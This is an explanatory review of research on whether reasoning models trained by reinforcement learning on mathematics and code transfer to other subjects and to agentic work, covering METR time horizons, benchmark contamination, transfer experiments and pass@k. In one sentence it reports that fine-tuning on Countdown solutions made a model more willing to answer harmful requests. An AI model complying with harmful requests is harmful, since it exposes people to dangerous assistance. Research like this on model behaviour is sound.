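# Do reasoning models generalise beyond their training tasks? Transfer, direct training and the growth of AI autonomy

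## What reasoning models are trained on, and what would count as generalising

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known family, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek and Google soon released their own. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models. The training problems came at first mostly from mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. People want the models for a much wider range of work, and it is disputed how far practice on checkable problems improves a model at anything else.

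If the gains spread to other kinds of work without direct training, progress in mathematics and code is an early sign of progress nearly everywhere; otherwise, each new kind of work has to wait until a developer builds training for it. The question was still unsettled in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review's coverage treated the central question as whether gains on checkable work carry over to work that is harder to measure.

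### One step of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This teaches it to reproduce the patterns of what people have written. Developers usually then train it further to make its answers helpful. The base model is the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

Suppose the next problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The answer is 9. The model writes, say, eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token with some randomness. Three attempts end in 9, and one of these uses the fact that 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1, so only 7^4 matters. The other five give wrong answers. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the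 successful attempts a little more likely and the unsuccessful ones a little less likely.

One simple rule sets the size of each push by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's own score. The average here is 3/8, so a correct attempt counts for +0.625 and a wrong one for −0.375. Under this rule, a problem that all eight attempts solve, or that none of them solves, has no effect, so the developer needs a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Training then moves to the next problem and continues until the computing budget runs out. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

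The program checks only the final answer, so training makes every part of a successful chain of reasoning more likely, including the fact about powers of seven, the trick of shrinking an exponent, and perhaps a pause to recheck a line. Rechecking would also help with a legal memo or a broken spreadsheet, but the fact about powers of seven would not. The training method alone therefore doesn't show how much of what a model learns is useful elsewhere.

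Reasoning models are not always trained by reinforcement learning alone. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that DeepSeek got its best results with R1 by first training the model to imitate thousands of long worked solutions. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their methods, so it is unclear whether they do the same.

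### Why mathematics and code came first

Rewarding successful attempts is an old idea, used in the 2010s to train systems that mastered Atari games, Go and Dota 2. Language models lacked a cheap way to grade attempts. If a person has to read every attempt, the developer's budget for readers limits the number of attempts, and fewer people are qualified to grade harder problems. In mathematics, a program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof. In programming, a developer can run tests or time the code. With automatic grading, computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can go on. Toner gives other reasons for the focus on coding (it sells, and AI companies are full of people who know how to do it), but she puts automatic grading first.

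She points out that suitable problems are those whose answers are easy to check, though people often describe them as those with a right answer. Whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes laboratory work. A poem under strict formal constraints has no single correct version, yet a program can easily tell whether a given poem meets them. The Allen Institute for AI trained its November 2024 model, Tülu 3, partly on tasks that are similarly easy to check, such as writing answers of a set length or answers that avoid certain words. How hard a problem is to check can change over time.

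She therefore asks where, beyond mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much gains in areas with automatic grading carry over to areas without it.

The most flexible way to grade attempts is to have a language model judge them. It can grade almost anything, but its grades may not match what the developer cares about, and developers can find out where the method works only by trying it. Developers can also build tasks for agents (models that act through tools) in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

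Toner already saw some spillover. Models trained on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes and backtrack, and to break problems into parts, which are useful habits in almost any task. Liang and colleagues had also found in 2022 that models pre-trained on code beat text models on reasoning problems, even ones posed in ordinary language. That earlier evidence is suggestive, but it concerns a different stage of training.

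Her own guess combines the two. Automatic grading would extend to a few more areas, a small part of what people want from AI, and the resulting models would then need only small hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples, to become excellent at many other things. Spillover in this form would reduce the training a new task needs, rather than produce skill at an untrained task. She leaves open how much each dataset would cover, from one for "be a personal assistant" to separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

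### Near and far transfer

Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was not in the training, and such tasks can be closer to the training or further from it. The nearest case is a new problem of a trained type, such as an unseen competition algebra question. Success there rules out plain memorising but little else. A new subject is further away, as when a model trained on mathematics answers questions in chemistry or law, though the task is still to read a question, think, and give a short reply. A new form of work is further still. An agent that has to repair a large program or fill in forms on a website must act over many steps, look for information it was not given, and deal with the results of its earlier actions.

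People can disagree about whether reasoning models "generalise" because they have in mind different distances between the training tasks and the test. That distance depends on what the models were trained on, which outsiders may not know. Bengio and colleagues report that the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% by October 2025. If the models were trained only on mathematics and code, the rise would suggest transfer to a new subject. But a developer could also have trained on thousands of similar science questions, since they are multiple choice and a program can mark the answers. In that case, the models would have generalised only to new questions of a familiar type.

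### Autonomy and the time horizon

The furthest kind of transfer concerns autonomy, the ability to complete a task of many steps without human help. Exam scores are a poor guide to it. METR researcher David Rein said in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but often failed at tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore ranks tasks by how long they take a person who already has the relevant skill. Rein hopes this ranking is closer to measuring agency, or something like the number of actions a task requires, though he says the link is an open question.

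The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times (researchers estimated the length where there were none). Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program decided whether it had succeeded. To these results the researchers fitted, for each model, a logistic curve:

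p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The larger β is, the faster p falls as tasks get longer.

For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms so that one unit is one doubling of task length, would have a σ(0.6), or about 65%, chance of success on a 30-minute task. On a two-hour task, its chance would be σ(−0.6), or about 35%. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which its chance of success is 0.8. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386, so 0.6 × log₂(60/t) = 1.386. This gives log₂(60/t) = 2.31 and 60/t = 4.96, so t is about 12 minutes. In a March 2026 post on the statistics, METR (2026) gives the general formula for the horizon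 at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The post uses natural logarithms, which change the slope from 0.6 to about 0.87 but give the same answer.

This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two figures are not independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that occasionally fails trivial tasks gets a flatter curve, which can raise its 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

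A horizon of two hours means that a model can replace two hours of human labour half the time, as METR (2026) explains in a January note. It does not mean that the model can work for two hours, and the model is usually much quicker than the person. Nor can people safely hand over every two-hour job, because some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. The horizon also depends on whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times.

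A time horizon is also specific to the set of tasks used to measure it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar curve to nine other benchmarks, with an added term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and found that horizons differed between domains by orders of magnitude. The original tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Lee (2026) objects in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that much real work is none of these, because people may not agree on what needs doing or whether somebody did it well.

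### Four causes of a higher score

When a new model beats an old one on a test, transfer is one possible cause. Another is direct training, in which the developer has built data, environments or rewards for that kind of task. (An environment is a simulated workplace, program or game in which a model acts and its result is scored.) The new model may also have had more computing power at run time or a better scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Test items may even have leaked into its training data. Several of these causes can contribute at once, but only transfer gives a reason to expect gains on work that nobody has trained for.

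Leaks are the easiest to look for, because an evaluator can compare public items with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the 50% horizons of most models moved by 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from five public tasks in machine-learning engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result, which seems reasonable. But the comparison cannot detect direct training, because a developer that had trained a model on its own optimisation tasks would have raised the model's scores on METR's tasks without seeing them.

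Researchers can separate the effects of run-time computing and scaffolds from those of the model by changing one thing at a time. They can test the same model in an old and a new scaffold, then an old and a new model in the same scaffold with the same budget. The effect of run-time computing and scaffolds can be large. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, after 1,024 attempts at each problem, from which OpenAI chose the answer by a method it did not disclose. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the gain on METR's chart by May 2026 likely came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses (or scaffolds), not from larger models. This is a plausible hypothesis, but he offers no experiment that holds the model fixed. Kwa and colleagues had kept the scaffold nearly constant, with exceptions for o1 and its preview version, which seemed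 to struggle with tools in the standard one. They also found that most models stopped improving long before they ran out of tokens, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have made the older models perform as well as the newer ones. The separation is never quite clean, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of a long chain of working.

Direct training is the hardest to rule out. As METR concedes, any task that a program can grade can serve as a training environment, so a benchmark has to be more realistic than developers' own training environments to avoid overstating the models' abilities. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* adds that METR's data held only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics are public. A developer that trained for those topics would raise its models' horizon, perhaps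 unintentionally. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 could come from training models to act over many steps, which might be a one-time gain. Rein says that METR chose software partly because developers concentrate on it. He accepts that this overstates what the models can do elsewhere, but replies that if the methods are general, applying them to other work may be fairly easy. That would be a forecast of more direct training, and it does not depend on transfer.

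The pattern of gains can help distinguish direct training from transfer. A jump on one kind of task but not on closely related ones suggests direct training, while a similar rise on work that no developer had a reason to target suggests transfer. A broad rise is ambiguous if the developer trained on a broad range of tasks. Settling the question requires knowing what the model was trained on, which companies rarely disclose. Toner could not resolve the case of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on new browsing datasets. It may have found a way to grade web research automatically and trained on it at great scale, which would be direct training. Or a small amount of browsing practice may have been enough because o3, the underlying model, had already learned so much from mathematics and code. OpenAI's description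 fits either account and omits the size of the browsing datasets, which would help considerably in deciding between them.

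## Open models trained on one subject and tested on others

Researchers who cannot see what a company trained its model on can train one themselves. They use reinforcement learning (RL) to train an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on a single subject, usually mathematics, and test it on other subjects before and after the training. They then know exactly what the RL covered, though they usually know much less about the model's pre-training.

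Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with a survey of more than 20 open reasoning models that did well in mathematics. They sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, medicine and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To compare the models, they defined a transferability index. For each group g, it starts from the average relative gain over the base model:

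ΔR_g = average, over the benchmarks in g, of (score after − score before) / score before

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

TI_non = 100 × ΔR_non / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means that the percentage rise in scores outside mathematics was half the rise in mathematics, and a negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell. Models trained by RL consistently had higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions from another source, often a stronger model. Many of the fine-tuned models got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But the surveyed models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the survey could not show that the training method caused these differences.

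The team therefore trained one model in both ways on the same mathematics problems, about 47,000 of them. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, the team kept those with correct final answers, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them. For RL, the team used only the correct final answers, to grade the smaller model's own attempts. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

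| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
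| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods raised the model's mathematics score. RL also raised every other score, including programming by 11 points and science by 15. Supervised fine-tuning helped almost as much with science, but it lowered the programming score and sharply reduced scores on the last four benchmarks.

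The index is less reliable than the scores, partly because a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index is +29 for the RL model and −41 for the fine-tuned one. But nearly nine-tenths of the RL model's result comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. On the other three benchmarks alone, its index would be about 5. The formula also divides by the gain in mathematics, which distorts the index when that gain is small. Another model, which learned from solutions that the teacher wrote without long working, gained very little in mathematics and has an index of −250, although it lost less outside mathematics than the model at −41.

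The published indices for other reasoning tasks are 80 for RL and 69 for supervised fine-tuning, but recalculating them from the published scores gives about 84 and 86. Both indices depend almost entirely on ACPBench, where every trained model scored between 65% and 69%. Since such different training produced similar gains, the models may mostly have learned to present their answers in the expected form.

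RL's advantage on everyday tasks is mostly that it avoids making models worse. Instruction following, for example, improved by less than one point. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained only on mathematics. RL left them with a more even mix of skills than supervised fine-tuning did, but gains outside mathematics were limited.

### Learning from one's own text and from someone else's

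The two runs used the same problems but different solutions. RL is on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just written, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is off-policy because the teacher wrote the text.

RL can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. A successful attempt is in the model's own style, so reinforcing it requires fairly small changes to its weights. A teacher's solution contains many tokens that the student would rarely produce, and supervised fine-tuning makes all of them more likely, whether they are essential steps or just habits of phrasing. The student uses the same weights to write emails and answer simple questions, so these changes can affect unrelated tasks. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict each token from the teacher's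 preceding words, but in use the model has to continue its own. If its own text differs sharply from the teacher's, its training has not prepared it to continue.

Huan and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens before and after training. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the RL model, the divergence was 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on instruction-following tasks. For the model fine-tuned on solutions without long working, it was 0.372 and 0.283. In one example, they asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's reply ranked differently than in the base model, compared with 158 in the reply from the model fine-tuned on long working. The latter reply was full of words such as "Wait"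 and "Alternatively". Part of that difference must come from length, since a model that reasons at length writes more tokens.

They also reduced the models' internal activations to two dimensions and measured how far these had shifted. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for supervised fine-tuning with long working. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, though the RL model's average score had risen from 46% to 53% and the fine-tuned model's had fallen to 21%. This measure doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's decline. The changes in token probabilities fit the explanation better, but the correlation doesn't show that they caused the decline.

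The first experiment left open whether RL itself mattered or only the fact that the model learned from its own text. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 reports further experiments and identifies on-policy training as the key, whether by RL or supervised learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a related test, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to give shorter answers by imitating its own correct ones. When the researchers kept collecting fresh answers during training, the model's answers became much shorter and stayed accurate. With a fixed set, the answers shortened less and accuracy dropped substantially. This supports the general idea, but it concerns brevity in mathematics, not transfer.

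But off-policy training does not always do lasting harm. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had. They then continued for eight passes. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, but later recovered and overtook the base model's. By the end, GPQA Diamond had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%, and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. The model's answers grew very long early in training, with many unproductive detours, and became shorter as its scores recovered.

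Transfer depended on repetition and on the quality of the solutions. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. A mathematics dataset with weaker solutions cut the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%, even after full training. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the GPQA Diamond score to 53.0%. The game teaches no science, so the model had probably picked up habits such as backtracking and checking. The training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

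Ren and colleagues varied supervised fine-tuning and showed that one pass through the data is too short a test of off-policy training. They did not compare it with RL, so their results do not show which method does better in the end. On-policy training seems to protect other skills from the start, whereas off-policy training needs good solutions and many repetitions to protect them as well. DeepSeek's R1 had both kinds of training, so the distinction matters for real reasoning models as well as for experiments.

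### How far practice on one subject reaches

Programming is among the subjects that gain most from training on mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, though the training contained almost no programming. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, stayed at 43.4%. The training therefore helped with programming but not with science, which differs from the result for the 14-billion-parameter model.

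Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Results in mathematics, code and science improved noticeably after training in other subjects, but results in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model had trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

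The researchers suggest that Qwen had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out those skills. Difficulty could also explain the results, because within mathematics and code, the easier benchmarks gained from training in other subjects, but AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench gained much less. Scores hardly changed on the benchmarks where they started lowest, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Since several of these benchmarks are in logic and simulation, it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or difficulty limited the gains. On zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, five existing models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored no more than 1.2%. The team's own 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, trained on all six subjects including such puzzles, scored 39% and 45%.

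In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found wider transfer in a smaller model. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, on one category of problem at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised its score in a category they call cognition from 11.6% to 24.9%. Some scores fell slightly, mostly by about two points on ARC-style puzzles.

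In one puzzling result, training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points, although the model made little progress on the games. The gain can hardly have come from skill at the games. More likely, the training improved something common to all the tasks, such as working step by step or giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

Subjects that depend on specialist knowledge seem harder to improve through training on other subjects. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared mathematics and code with what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, such as medical, legal and financial questions. They used RL to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one of these areas. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. It improved at programming, so the loss came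 from the knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on code also became worse at those questions.

The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-intensive questions. The researchers suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured reasoning. That is possible, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the training did not improve the model in the subject it was trained on.

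They also tested 18 existing RL-trained models against their base models. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subjects, which leaves little improvement to transfer. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their subjects, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3. Still, 12 of the 18 got worse outside their subjects, so the overall result doesn't depend only on those three.

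Even programming doesn't always benefit from training on mathematics. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average on two puzzle benchmarks rose from 9% to 24%, but its average on two programming benchmarks fell from 67% to 61%. Training only on Countdown, a number puzzle, cut the programming average to 30%. But training on puzzles about who is lying raised the model's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, from 56% to 68%.

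All these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Yin and colleagues also tested open-ended conversation, where no single reply is correct. They varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, although the two usually change together. Some runs used an answer checker, and others used a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to score a whole reply. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares replies to ordinary requests, the base model had a win rate of 4%. RL on mathematics raised it to 30% with an answer checker and 34% with a reward model. RL on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 61%. A different judge model gave lower scores, but chat training still scored highest.

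Transfer in the other direction was almost complete. The model trained on chat prompts scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the one trained on mathematics with an answer checker, and the two did equally well on HumanEval. The chat model was never given correct answers to compare with its own, though its reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning. Mathematics training kept a clear lead only on AIME, the hardest of these mathematics tests, with 14.3% against 11.7%. Checkable skills therefore improved under very different kinds of training, while good conversation required training closer to the task. Mathematics training made the model much better at conversation, but more training with an answer checker would probably not have closed the gap. An existing model trained that way on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, also scored only 30% on conversation.

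### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how models present their answers. A pre-trained model is built to continue text, so it may be able to solve a problem but not give the answer in the form a grading program requires. Any training that corrects this can raise scores in many subjects. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially scored 32.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, while a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 58.5%. After RL on mathematics, the larger model scored 87.2%. It could probably already program but had trouble following the test's conventions.

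Li and colleagues' puzzle results include a similar case. After mathematics training, their pre-trained model rose from 0.3% to 21% on zebra puzzles, while a version that already followed instructions fell slightly, from 31.5% to 29.7%. Both versions improved on puzzles about liars, so the gain there was probably not just a matter of format.

Format can also make training appear harmful. Mathematics training raised Li and colleagues' model from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but lowered it from 65% to 39% on MBPP, although both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises. After training on puzzles about liars, the model scored 3%, 52% or 64% on MBPP, compared with 65% before training, depending only on the template, the fixed wording placed around each question.

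Different teams report different scores for the same model even before any further training. On MATH500, Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base at 60.4%, while Ren and colleagues measured it at 77.8%. This gap is as large as many of the effects the experiments are meant to measure.

Better formatting does not explain all of the improvement from training. Yin and colleagues examined the mistakes of their 4-billion-parameter models on MATH500 and found that training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of problems to about 20%. Before training, the base model reasoned correctly but presented its answer wrongly on only 1.8% of problems, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from better reasoning.

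Transfer also depends on the starting model. Hu and colleagues began with a small Qwen model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. If it had already acquired general habits such as checking its work, further RL could add mainly subject-specific skills, which are the least likely to transfer. A model that has only been pre-trained can still gain the general habits. But starting with a model that has had more training can also help. When Li and colleagues trained on code, the MATH500 score of their pre-trained model fell from 56% to 51%, but that of the instruction-following version rose from 69% to 72%.

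Teams also trained on problems of different difficulty and stopped at different times. Cheng and colleagues found that training mainly on hard mathematics problems, rather than a mixture, raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. In their main comparison, they kept the version of each model with the best average across all subjects, which favours models that transfer well. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the gap between mathematics and other subjects grew as RL continued and then levelled off. Ren and colleagues instead saw a recovery during supervised fine-tuning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the results differ.

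The studies also differ in how closely the test subjects resemble the training subjects. The problems in Reasoning Gym are all short exercises with exact answers, so its algorithm and algebra problems have more in common than mathematics and law do. Together, the experiments suggest that RL on mathematics often improves performance on other short reasoning problems in subjects that pre-training covered well. They give much less reason to expect gains in unfamiliar puzzles or specialist knowledge.

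### New ability or ability already there

If very different kinds of practice all improve familiar subjects, the training may be drawing out ability that pre-training had left unused. Cheng and colleagues list several experiments from 2025 that support this view. Models improved at reasoning when the rewards were random or even wrong, when they trained on a single example, and when they trained only to be more confident, without being given any answers. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Most of the transfer experiments also used Qwen, so their results may not hold for other models. In Reasoning Gym's comparison, training on generated mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points, but raised the score of a similar-sized Llama model, from Meta, by only 1.1.

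Researchers try to distinguish new ability from latent ability with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, it shows which problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

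In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other, so its average accuracy rises from 5% to 30%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 100 attempts succeeds, the base model's expected score is over 99%, while the trained model's is 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem. The two models score about the same with 13 attempts per problem, and the base model is ahead from 14 onwards.

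Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue's team found that RL did not improve pass@k when k was large. Yue's team concluded that current RL makes a model find correct lines of reasoning more often, but that the base model could already find them.

Cheng and colleagues replied that the result depends on the task and the model. On AIME 2024, the base model caught up with their 7-billion-parameter RL model at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in pre-training data, RL let models of both sizes solve problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts. The RL models had trained directly on zebra puzzles, so this is evidence of new ability but not of transfer.

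They also found that RL makes a model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts help less. Sampling tokens with more randomness restored some of the variety. A low pass@k can therefore mean that the model is repeating itself, not that it has lost an ability. They cite another 2025 reply, in which Liu and colleagues found that much longer RL produced strategies the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, especially in areas where the base model had started out weak.

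In 2026, Yin and colleagues found that their RL models beat the base model on 90 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. This was true of the model trained on chat and those trained on questions with checkable answers. But in the 7-billion-parameter case above, the base model caught up only at 64 attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could end too early to show the base model catching up.

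Pass@k also has the weakness of rewarding lucky answers when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. A correct answer among many attempts therefore does not prove that the model could reason its way to it. A correct answer that appears once in 64 attempts is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. For that person, making a rare success reliable is a gain in what the model can do, even if the ability was there before.

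The dispute still matters for transfer, because if RL mostly draws out abilities the model learned in pre-training, its benefits can spread quickly across familiar subjects but will be small where pre-training taught the model little. That fits the contrast Cheng and colleagues found between mathematics, code and science on one side and logic, simulation and tables on the other. The clearest case so far of RL creating new ability comes from direct training on the task. The evidence is compatible with RL doing both, in proportions that vary with the subject and the model.

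### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their training was brief. Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs each took about three hours on eight graphics processors and limited answers to 3,072 tokens. Frontier developers can train far larger models for much longer and let them reason at greater length. A failure to transfer in a small experiment might disappear with more training, as it did when Ren and colleagues went from one training pass to eight. Gains from transfer might also be smaller in a frontier model, if they came mostly from general habits that it already has.

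Results conflict on whether larger models transfer better. When trained on the same mathematics solutions, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on LiveCodeBench, while the 8-billion-parameter version gained two. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without learning to reason better. But when Hu and colleagues compared existing models of different sizes, the larger ones gained more in their training subjects than outside them. These comparisons involve different training methods and only a few models, so they don't support a forecast for models many times larger.

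Frontier developers are also unlikely to train on only one subject. When Cheng and colleagues mixed all six of their subjects, the resulting model usually did as well in each subject as a model trained only on that subject, and sometimes better. They then trained models on their full collection of 92,000 problems and tested them on two benchmarks outside the six subjects, IFEval and LiveBench (a mixed set of questions). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.8% on IFEval and 18.6% on LiveBench, slightly below a rival trained on a narrower range of subjects. The 32-billion-parameter model matched the best rival on IFEval and scored almost six points higher on LiveBench. Broader training may help more with unseen tasks in larger models, but this evidence comes from only two benchmarks.

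Repeating these experiments with frontier-sized models would still leave out much of what people want from AI agents. The models answered self-contained questions and did not have to act over many steps in an environment. Yin and colleagues leave tasks that require this to future work. A model that has learned to check its algebra may also check whether a command worked, but a benchmark of written answers does not test this.

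## Agents trained in some environments and tested in new ones

Unlike a mathematics problem, an agent's surroundings change as it acts, and the agent usually sees only part of them. It has to choose a tool, call it in the right format, read the result and keep track of what it has already done. If it refunds the wrong order, for example, it has to notice the mistake and reverse the refund before going on.

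Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. If it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, its chance would rise to 60%.

A grader also usually scores a run only at the end, and the training algorithm then gives every action in the run the same credit. Suppose that two of 16 attempts at a 20-step task succeed. Training makes every action in those two runs more likely, including any pointless searches, and every action in the other 14 less likely, including good steps that came before the mistake that made the run fail. Useful actions can be separated from useless ones only by averaging over many runs, so an agent may learn habits that happen to work in one environment and do harm in another.

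### A trip-planning environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use environments, for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. In their terms, an environment defines the actions an agent can take and their effects, and each task adds an instruction and a grader. One environment can hold many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, might support hundreds.

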